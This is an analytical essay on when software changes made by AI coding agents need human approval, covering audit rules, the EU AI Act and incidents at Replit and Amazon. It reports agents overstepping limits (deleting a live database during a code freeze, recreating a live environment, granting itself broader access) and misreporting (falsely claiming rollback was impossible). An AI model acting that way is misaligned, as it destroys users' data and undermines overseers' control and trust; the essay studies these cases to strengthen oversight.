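With 100 tests per group, the company would have a good chance of distinguishing an approver who catches 14% from one who catches 30%. It should also record how long approvers take and how many good actions they refuse, because the rule depends on *c* and *f* as well as *d*. To find out what approvers add to a classifier, it should use test actions that the classifier has already let through.

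Careful approval of major changes would take longer to study. A company that makes ten such changes a day could hardly use more than one in twenty as a test without making its approvers more watchful. At that rate, it would need 200 working days to collect 100 results, so several companies would probably have to pool theirs.

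## What approval of software changes has been for

Companies required people to approve software changes long before agents wrote any of them, and catching harmful changes was only one reason. They also wanted to make fraud harder, keep teams from disrupting each other's work and have evidence to show auditors. An approver who misses most dangerous commands may still serve some of these purposes.

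### Approval before agents

Most companies use some mixture of these arrangements:

- *Peer review.* Another developer reads the code before it joins the main copy of the program.
- *Change advisory boards.* A group from outside the team, often including managers from several departments, approves or refuses planned changes.
- *Pre-approved routine changes.* The company approves a kind of change once, such as renewing a website's security certificate by a written procedure. Staff then make such changes without asking again.
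- *Emergency changes.* Staff fix an outage immediately, and the company reviews and approves the fix afterwards.
- *Separation of duties.* Whoever makes a change may not release it alone.

Suppose a developer has corrected the tax rounding in the invoicing program. A peer reviewer might notice that the new code gets refunds wrong. A board would probably miss that, but one of its members might know that the finance department is closing its books this week, so the release should wait. If the developer has hidden a line in the code that sends refunds to their own bank account, the reviewer's honesty matters as much as their skill. Next year's auditor will want to know who approved the change, even if nothing was wrong with it.

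Companies often expect one approval to serve several of these purposes. Some set up change advisory boards to comply with regulations and others after a run of failed releases, according to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post from Octopus Deploy, which sells release software. A board can satisfy the regulator without making releases more reliable.

### Which purposes survive when an agent writes the code

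Agents make mistakes too, so someone or something still has to look for errors. Review also affects how many people understand the code. When one developer reviews another's code, both usually understand it afterwards. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it, and if the reviewer just skims it, nobody will.

Coordination matters more if agents produce more changes, but much of it requires only information. For example, software can check a calendar and hold a release until the finance department has closed its books. A board is more useful when departments want different things. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme at Google, suggests that boards weigh in on decisions such as whether a faster launch is worth the business risk. Such decisions need someone with the authority to make them, whether a person or an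 agent wrote the code.

Auditors now also need to know who asked for a change, because a log that names an agent as the author doesn't show this. In a survey by the software company JetBrains, teams that use AI mentioned difficulty tracking which changes it had made, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026). A machine can keep the record, but the record is evidence of authorisation only if someone with authority approved the change.

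Pre-approval is harder to extend to agents. A company that pre-approves certificate renewals trusts a procedure that has worked before and expects staff to follow it each time. An agent told to renew a certificate may find another way to stop the error messages, perhaps by switching off the check that rejected the old certificate. Pre-approval still makes sense if the agent can only run a fixed script.

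In *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends different levels of approval for different changes to an agent. Slightly rewording its instructions requires only automated checks, while connecting a new tool also requires peer review. Giving the agent more autonomy or changing its guardrails requires approval from a technical lead and a business owner. An agent widening its own access rights (change D) would probably fall into this last group. If an approver doesn't respond in time, AWS suggests passing risky changes to a backup approver but letting low-risk ones through automatically, so the approver has only a veto over those.

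Requiring approval after an emergency change can't prevent the harm the change does, but it lets the company reverse a bad fix and discourages staff from calling everything an emergency. When an agent makes the changes, someone other than the agent has to decide what counts as an emergency, because an agent that could declare its own emergencies could skip every other approval step.

### Is a person a second person to their own agent?

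DORA describes separation of duties as a requirement that someone other than the author approve each change, so that no individual controls the whole process. A developer who gives an agent a task and then approves the result still controls the whole process. This defeats the purpose of the rule, even though the arrangement seems to meet the requirement if the agent is the author.

This matters most for fraud. Suppose one developer in 1,000 would steal from the company if they could. If the company picks a reviewer at random, the chance that the developer and the reviewer are both dishonest is about one in a million. If developers approve their own agents' changes, a dishonest developer can act alone, and the risk is back to one in 1,000. Thieves may look for an accomplice, so requiring a second person doesn't reduce the risk quite that much.

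The developer does provide a second check on the agent. If the agent follows malicious instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, an honest developer may notice something odd in the code. The developer may also catch ordinary bugs, but probably not errors in their own instructions. A developer who has misunderstood the tax rule will approve code that repeats the mistake. A colleague could catch all of these problems, as well as fraud by the developer.

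Adding a second agent as reviewer doesn't prevent fraud if the same developer controls both agents. An agent that the security team runs, with settings the developer can't change, could make fraud harder because the developer would have to fool it. So an agent can do the second check, as long as the person who requested the change doesn't control it.

### Does outside approval reduce failures?

Since 2015, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) has studied how companies release software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) used a survey of about 1,000 people to compare formal approval by a board or senior manager with lighter processes. Respondents whose organisations required such outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

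It did find support for one explanation of how approval might make things worse. If every release has to wait for a board, teams release their changes in larger batches. More can go wrong in a larger batch, and when something does, the cause is harder to find.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it looks, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed. Waiting for a board takes time, so some link between boards and low performance is almost inevitable. The result about failures is more informative, but it doesn't prove that boards are useless. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so boards may be more common where the software was already fragile. If boards brought the failure rate in those organisations down to the average, a survey would find no difference.

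Other research has found similar results, with similar limits. A 2018 book based on DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017 also found that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery but not with the share of changes that failed. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, using the research firm's own data, reports that sending every change to a board was not correlated with fewer failures or better availability.

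Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms. The firms' change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and in some firms the board did not reject any changes during 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki. The boards may have been a formality, or teams may have submitted only changes that were ready. A board could also have been useful without rejecting anything, for example by moving two releases to different weekends.

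DORA recommended replacing outside approval with peer review during development, backed by automatic tests and monitoring. It also suggested fixed limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a certain amount, even if a colleague has approved it. People who clearly understood the process for getting a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group of performers.

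### Delivery with AI

The advice to rely on peer review dates from a time when people wrote the code and reviewers could mostly keep up. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as higher throughput, often with less stability. Google Cloud (2025) explains that faster development exposes weaknesses in later stages of the process, so more changes lead to instability unless a company has strong automated testing and quick feedback.

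These are still survey results. DORA asked people to estimate what percentage of their changes had degraded the service and needed a fix. About 38% of respondents put it above 16%, but few people could give that percentage accurately from memory.

DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organisations that adopt AI will become less productive for a while before they benefit. One cause is a "verification tax", which InfoQ (2026) explains as the effort of reviewing AI-generated code. Another is that testing and change approval can't handle the extra volume. DORA treats the dip as an investment that pays off later. Google, which owns DORA, sells AI coding tools and has an interest in companies seeing the dip that way.

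Records of actual changes also show a bottleneck in review. The software company LinearB examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. ETN says a major problem is that a change an agent makes by itself may have no owner to see it through review.

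Some teams have responded by skipping review. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, followed about 22,000 developers for two years. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports that merges without any review rose by 31.3% in Faros's data, while the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled. Most of that increase in incidents must have a cause other than the extra unreviewed merges, such as riskier changes or more careless reviews. If unreviewed changes were no riskier than before, 31% more of them could raise the incident rate by at most 31%, even if they had caused every incident.

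### Rules for accounts, cards and banks

Companies can't always replace a board with whatever works best, because some of them also have to satisfy rules on financial reporting, card payments or banking.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron, requires the management of a listed company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Act doesn't mention approval of software changes, but software matters because it produces many of the figures. For example, the auditing standard AS 2201 lets auditors avoid repeating some tests of an automated control if nobody has changed it and the company's controls over program changes work.

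For a listed company, then, the tax rounding fix is part of what management has to vouch for. The company needs to show that nobody can alter the invoicing program without authority, and it can do so with peer review and a good log. The law requires this mainly to make executives answer to investors and auditors for the accounts, and also to prevent errors and fraud.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard applies to businesses that handle card data, usually through their contracts. DORA cites it as one framework that requires separation of duties. Under version 4.0.1, every change to a live system needs a documented reason, an assessment of its effect on security, approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. If a company reviews its own code manually, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve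 the code before release. The standard also accepts automated code review, but the change still needs documented approval.

The standard is mostly meant to prevent one harm, the theft of card data. It also requires companies to separate development roles from roles in live systems, and gives accountability as the reason. It doesn't specify who the author of a change is when a developer instructs an agent to write it.

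The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is unrelated to Google's research programme of the same initials, comes closer to an answer. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), it has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It can also affect companies that supply these firms with agents, because the firms must include certain terms in their contracts.

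Article 9 of the Resilience Act requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. Management must approve the process. A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, adds that for most firms the functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request or implement them. A bank's developer who asks an agent for a change has requested it, so the developer seems to break this rule by also approving it, whether the developer or the agent counts as the author. The regulation also requires firms to reassess and approve emergency changes after making them.

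The Resilience Act's purpose is again to prevent harm, mainly failures that would cut people off from their money or spread to other firms. It doesn't expressly require a human to approve each change, presumably because its drafters assumed one would. A bank that wanted a machine to approve changes would have to convince its supervisor that the machine was independent of the developers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

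The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than software changes. It has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official text that includes amendments up to July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

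- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely on a system's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the law requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. So an approval gate is one way to provide oversight, and live monitoring with a stop button may be another. The Act requires approval before action in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation using the system acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

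Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That is mainly the harm-prevention ground, although fundamental rights also cover some of the concerns behind the argument from respect. But Article 14 requires that *people* be able to oversee the system, so a provider can't comply with a machine check alone, however well it works.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed even if the standards aren't ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's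 briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The GDPR's rules on automated decisions already cover many loan refusals.

Nannini and colleagues don't list coding agents as high-risk in themselves, but the systems these agents edit may be high-risk. The Act's list includes AI systems that dispatch ambulances and ones that decide who gets a loan, so changes C and E could each alter a high-risk system. The rules don't apply to most high-risk systems in use before the new dates unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A lender that lets an agent rework its old credit-scoring system in 2028 could therefore bring the system under Article 14.

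### When must an agent wait for confirmation?

Nannini and colleagues also considered when a high-risk agent must let people intervene before it acts. Their April 2026 analysis starts with irreversible actions, such as emailing outsiders, making payments, changing live databases and releasing code. Irreversibility alone doesn't make prior intervention necessary, and the provider first has to assess what risk remains after its other safeguards. If irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing the action afterwards is not sufficient. The system then needs ways for people to intervene in real time, including confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits that the organisation using the agent can adjust.

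Suppose an AI agent sends rejection emails to job applicants. Nobody can unsend them, but if the job stays open for a month, a recruiter who finds a mistake the next day can apologise and invite the candidate to an interview, so a daily review might be enough. If the company fills the job the same afternoon, a candidate whom the agent rejected because of their age has lost the chance for good, and the case for having a recruiter confirm rejections before the agent sends them is much stronger.

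This interpretation comes from compliance specialists, and no court has tested it. It is narrower than the common advice to require approval for every irreversible action. Article 14 is not meant to protect a company's profits, so the risk of losing a billing database would not by itself require approval, even if the loss could ruin the company.

Confirmation can cause less delay if the agent doesn't have to stop all its work. Nannini and colleagues recommend pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The recruitment agent could keep scheduling interviews for one job while someone checks its rejections for another. Once the person decides, the software should reassess the dependent steps before running them, because circumstances may have changed.

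*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) casts doubt on whether Article 14 can work for agents at all. It argues that the article assumes people can understand a system's actions in real time and can stop or reverse them. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a few minutes may not allow either. The objection is weaker for actions held for approval, since the agent waits while the person reads. But a person who sees only the last step may still not understand how the agent got there.

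Another weakness is that the provider's design only partly determines how well people oversee a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause people to rely too much on AI. A provider can clearly warn against trusting the agent too much, but the employer can still give one recruiter 400 rejections to confirm in a morning. The Act requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for each decision.

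## Incidents at Amazon and Replit

An approver, however competent, can stop only the actions that reach them. Between July 2025 and March 2026, AI tools played a part in three widely reported failures, one at the software company Replit and two at Amazon. As far as is known, none of them happened mainly because an approver read a dangerous request and missed the danger. Most of the facts come from interested parties. Replit and Amazon sell the tools involved, and the Financial Times, which first reported both Amazon stories, relied heavily on unnamed employees and internal documents.

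### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent twelve days building software with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the entire live database. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin's screenshots show the agent writing that it had also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

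That instruction describes an approval gate, but nothing in the software held the agent's changes until Lemkin had seen them.

If the agent had asked, Lemkin could probably have known to refuse, since deleting live data during a freeze is wrong whatever the code looks like. But the request would have had to make clear that the data was live. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use. A request that named the data but not the database could have looked like a routine clean-up of test records.

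The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually, while Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis credited the platform's saved checkpoints in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. Both may be true, if Lemkin started the rollback himself. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback covers database changes. Purvis said Replit had since made the agent search the documentation before it answers such questions.

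This error was on the cautious side, and Lemkin got the data back because he didn't take the agent's word for it. An agent that wrongly treats a deletion as harmless is more dangerous. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes such a case. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it erased the site's network, services and database, including years of course data. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and wrote afterwards that he had removed his own safety checks by letting the agent both make the changes and carry them out.

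Many companies require approval only for irreversible actions. That rule would have failed here if the agent had decided which actions were irreversible, so someone or something else has to make that judgment. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use a fixed script for critical tasks such as updating a database, and that the script can save an "undo file" describing the original state. An approver can check that this file exists without asking the agent. An undo file won't help with a bank transfer, however, and Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells rollback software, warned that one-way transactions and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse.

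Within two days, Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most here because it works whether or not a human approves the agent's actions.

Lemkin had also demanded an explanation from the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster 95 out of 100. This reply explains very little, even though it sounds like someone answering for their conduct. The agent had just been wrong about whether the data still existed, and there is no reason to trust it more about why it deleted the data.

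### Kiro and the missing second approval

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the whole setup a program runs on. A system that customers use was then down for 13 hours.

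Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and arguing that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China, according to GeekWire. In the rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted or discuss what Kiro did.

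The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in the company.

A second person would normally have had to approve such changes, according to the Financial Times. Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* relays Amazon employees' explanation that the company treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions, and that in both outages the engineers didn't need anyone else's approval. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address this point directly, but a spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which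 suggests that the route Kiro took hadn't already required it.

The two accounts are fairly consistent. It seems that nobody overruled a refusal or faked a sign-off. The engineer's role allowed changes to the live system without anyone else's approval, and Kiro could do whatever that role could do. An approval step in company policy does not stop an agent whose permissions let it skip that step.

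Kiro should have asked for approval earlier, since Amazon pointed out that by default it requests its user's authorisation before taking any action. That default doesn't establish whether Kiro asked on the day. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". Either the engineers had switched the requests off, or someone approved them without reading them properly, or the employee was simplifying.

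Amazon described the cause as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two are hard to separate when deciding what a human should approve. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but when Amazon's engineers gave Kiro that broad role, they also gave it more autonomy, whether they meant to or not.

A second approver might not have seen anything alarming. Engineers often delete and recreate test environments to get a clean copy. The approver would have needed to know that this environment was live and roughly how long it would take to rebuild. A colleague on the same team could have known both, and the senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". A colleague from another team, with a queue of requests to review, might well have approved the deletion.

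The outage affected one cost-tracking tool in one region, which by itself hardly justifies reviewing every change. The better reason for peer review is that a role with the same kind of excess permissions might delete something more important next time. Amazon said it acted to learn from the event, not because the impact was large.

The new safeguards included staff training and peer review. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the review requirement covers an agent's access. If the engineer who set Kiro to work can serve as the peer reviewer, the requirement adds nothing to the approval Kiro already requests by default.

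Amazon answered publicly for the outage as a company but blamed a user for it. Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, accuses Amazon in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. He also objects that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. This second complaint is weaker, because the 14,000 corporate workers Amazon cut in October were mostly middle managers, who may not have reviewed much code.

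The first complaint is stronger. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If the company urges engineers to use an agent, gives them a role with too many permissions, and then calls the result user error, the engineer starts to look like a moral crumple zone. But this engineer may have had real control over what Kiro did. It would help to know who set up the role, but Amazon didn't say in its rebuttal.

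### The March 2026 outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Three weeks after the Kiro story, the Financial Times reported on outages at Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four severe incidents in one week, including six hours on 5 March when shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. An internal briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The Decoder, in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, took the report to mean that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change.

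Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, which also contradicts Wharton's report that it had added such reviews. Amazon acknowledged that one of the incidents involved an AI tool, but said none involved AI-written code. Nolan adds, citing CNBC, that someone deleted the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting it was written for. They may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

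Amazon did tighten approval in another way, if internal documents obtained by Business Insider are accurate. NDTV reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Under what Treadwell called "controlled friction", engineers would need two people to review each change and would have to use an internal tool to document it and get it approved.

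The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial because it applies to every change on certain systems, whether or not engineers used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both without treating them as a contradiction. It is still disputed whether Treadwell ever planned a separate sign-off for AI-assisted work, as the newspaper took the email to mean. Amazon's denial doesn't rule out that it had such a plan and dropped it.

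The reset is also the more sensible of the two rules. It depends on what a change could break, which a company can look up, while a rule about AI-assisted changes depends on engineers reporting where they got their ideas. The one incident that Amazon connects to AI shows why the second rule would be hard to apply. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed advice from an AI tool that had drawn an inaccurate conclusion from an outdated internal wiki. A requirement to approve the agent's actions would not have applied, because the engineer took the action, and a search for AI-written code would have found none.

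A human was already in the loop and didn't catch the mistake. The engineer could have ignored the advice but apparently didn't know enough to see that it was wrong. Amazon hasn't published the change, so it is hard to say what a reviewer would have noticed. A reviewer who had worked on the system recently might have known that the wiki was out of date, but one who looked up the same wiki page or asked the same tool would probably have agreed with the engineer.

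This limits what a second reviewer can add. If two reviewers each independently catch 30% of harmful changes, together they catch 51%. If both check the change against the same outdated page, the figure stays close to 30%. Replit's remedy has the same weakness, since an agent that searches the documentation is only as accurate as the documentation. Testing the rollback on a copy would be more reliable than reading about it.

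David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, told Nolan about a similar error that didn't reach customers. An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's own systems. Loker thought the code might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the live database. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people there rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, a new review requirement would be less useful than it sounds.

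The largest reported loss had no reported connection to AI. According to the internal documents, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March that its AI assistant Q had helped to trigger, presumably the one with the outdated wiki. It lost 6.3 million in the outage on 5 March, which followed a change that someone had released without the formal documentation and approval process. Nobody has shown that an approver would have caught the fault. But for the second time in three months, a change had reached a live Amazon system without an approval that should have come first, and this time people could also release changes that way.

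Treadwell told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" and put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting, where colleagues could ask about them. In public, Amazon again blamed a user error, but this time it admitted that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It also updated its internal guidance. Amazon routinely investigates such failures internally, but The Stack counts only about one a year that leads to a full public account. Shoppers who lost their orders on 5 March learned from a leaked document that the change had skipped approval.

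## Which software changes by agents need a human's approval

The change behind Amazon's outage on 5 March went live without the approval that company policy required. But even a perfectly enforced approval policy can hold up the wrong changes. Which changes should wait depends on the purpose of approval. In this table, "yes" means the ground is a good reason to require a person's approval before that change takes effect.

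| Change | Accountability | Expected and irreversible harm | Risk to life | Principal's authority | Respect for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help page | No | No | No | No | No |
| B: billing database | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the principal asked for the deletion | No |
| C: ambulance routing | Yes | Yes, if approval is fast | Yes, if approval is fast | Only if priorities change | Only if some callers will wait longer |
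| D: agent's own access rights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E: lending rule | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes, along with appeals |

### The five verdicts

The agent should reword the help page (A) without asking. If the new text confuses people, any reader can restore the old version, and whoever runs the site can explain why an agent may edit it. The agent should ask first if the page tells staff what to do in a fire. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a middle course, in which the agent announces an action and leaves about 30 seconds for someone to cancel it. An announcement is hardly worth the interruption when anyone can correct the page later.

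Deleting the billing database (B) should wait for a human's approval, because the company can't recover the records if the backup fails. An approver can test the backup first and later explain why the deletion seemed safe. No lives depend on the deletion, and although customers have an interest in accurate records, the agent isn't judging any of them. Authority is another reason to wait if the agent's task was to speed up a slow database, since whoever asked for that probably didn't agree to lose the old database.

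Published advice differs on whether human approval is enough to let an agent take a destructive action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies in four other countries helped to write, recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, blocks destructive actions on live systems altogether and uses approval only for lesser changes.

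Under the cost–benefit rule, blocking a change is better than asking for approval when the approver is likely to approve it without checking. The company can often avoid this choice by delaying the deletion. The agent can build the new database beside the old one and switch billing over to it, and the company can keep the old one for a month. This costs a month of extra storage, and someone has to copy new payments into the old database in case the company needs to switch back. But by the time an approver considers the deletion, they know whether the new database works.

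It is easy to see how the new ambulance routing (C) could kill someone, so a person who understands dispatch and can explain the change should approve it. Staff can quickly undo the change, but someone could die before they do. If the old routing is faulty too, waiting for approval also endangers patients, so approval is worthwhile only if it is fast.

Authority and respect are reasons to require human approval in C if the change alters priorities. Removing a closed bridge from the map doesn't alter them, because the agent is doing what the dispatch centre wants. But if the agent shortens the average wait by making people in outlying villages wait longer, a person has to decide whether that is acceptable and defend the decision to the villagers.

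When an agent wants to widen its own access rights (D), the main reason to require approval is authority, because the agent would be removing a limit that someone chose to set. If nobody approves the change, nobody can explain later why the agent had the access. The change also makes later mistakes more harmful, and an administrator who withdraws the rights can't retrieve data that the agent has already sent elsewhere. The change itself breaks nothing, and it puts no lives at risk unless the new access reaches a system like the one in C.

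The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges, so a person should make the change rather than just approve it. An agent could also change its privileges less obviously, by editing a file that holds its permission settings. As a precaution, the coding agents described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) may edit a user's project files freely but have to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory.

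An agent may also grant far more access than anyone wanted. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check can catch such a mismatch, as the company's classifier did here, but someone still has to decide whether to grant the read-only access.

The lending rule (E) needs approval from someone with authority over the bank's lending, even if the edit is a single line that passes every test. The harm is uncertain, since a better rule could help applicants whom the old one wrongly refuses. If approval takes a week, some of those people will lose a loan they should have had. The bank accepts that delay so that a person decides whom it lends to and can defend the decision. The bank still needs to hear applicants' appeals after the rule is approved.

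### Using one criterion alone

Accountability is too broad a test for which changes need approval. Someone should be able to explain any change, even a badly worded help page, so every change would have to wait. But accountability is a good reason to require approval for deleting logs, which the other criteria tend to miss. Deleting logs breaks nothing and may be part of a clean-up the principal asked for, but afterwards nobody can find out what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding requests to delete logs until a human has reviewed them.

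Requiring approval only for irreversible changes would cover B but miss the other four. Expected harm is a better test, but its result depends on whose losses the company counts. A lender that evaluates E by unpaid loans and lost interest leaves out the harm to a family that is refused a loan.

The criterion of risk to life covers C, but not B or D, and probably not E. Losing a home after being refused a loan can damage someone's health, but nobody could predict which applicant would die of it, or how.

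The authority criterion covers D and E, but not changes the principal has already allowed. If the head of a dispatch centre tells an agent to improve the routing however it likes, C is authorised, but that doesn't make the patients any safer. The respect criterion covers E and some versions of C, and has little to do with B or D.

A company therefore needs several criteria, and it shouldn't average them. Suppose it scores D from 0 to 10 on each ground and gives it 10 for authority, 5 for accountability, 3 for harm and 0 for the other two. The average is 3.6, which makes D look like a minor change. It is better to treat each ground as a separate reason to require approval, any one of which can be enough.

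### Published schemes that combine criteria

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses five properties to decide how much autonomy an agent should have when it builds, defends or tests software:

- *Consequence*: how serious the harm would be if the action is wrong.
- *Reversibility*: whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- *Time-criticality*: whether the decision has to come faster than a competent person could review it.
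- *Verifiability*: whether a check that is independent of the agent can tell if the result is right.
- *Adversarial exposure*: whether an attacker could influence the inputs, or the action touches the AI's training data or the checks on it.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. An agent may act without supervision if undoing the action is automatic and fast, the harm would be small, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence. A person should approve the action if the harm would be serious or hard to undo and there is time for a proper review. If there isn't time, the agent may act within limits a person has already set, as long as the action is easy to undo or check. If the harm would be serious and nothing can check the result, the agent should only give advice.

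This gives sensible results for B. A successful restore of the backup is an independent check, so a person can then approve the deletion. Without that check, the agent should only advise.

C is a harder case. When time is short, the rule would let the agent install new routing without approval because staff can quickly restore the old version, but restoring it wouldn't undo any harm to a patient. Ghanem limits the framework to software security and notes that systems with physical effects need separate treatment, since people often can't undo them.

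The five properties do little to explain D and E. Ghanem's scheme still gives the right answer for both because it adds a list of decisions that humans should always make, including changes to a system's requirements (E) and to the limits on what an agent may do (D). The list makes authority a ground for approval, and it applies however reversible the change is. The scheme doesn't treat respect as a separate ground, so a lender that followed it would still have to set up appeals.

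The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts more weight on the agent's record and recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. That suits A and many small code fixes, where an agent quickly builds up a long record and mistakes do little harm.

A good record is less useful for the other changes. For B, it would have to be impractically long. Fixing a thousand sales reports doesn't entitle an agent to decide which systems it can reach. Likewise, for E, a record of reliable code doesn't show whom the bank should lend to. A record is evidence about the chance of harm, so it can weaken only the grounds for requiring approval that depend on that chance.

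Meta already relaxes review based on past results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had merged more than 331,000 changes after automated review. Meta's coding agent works from saved instructions, with one set for each kind of job. Changes made from a set can skip human review only after that set has a 60-day record with no incidents in live systems, few reversed changes, few rejections by humans and enough changes to judge by. A statistical risk score, an AI reviewer and ordinary tests then check each change.

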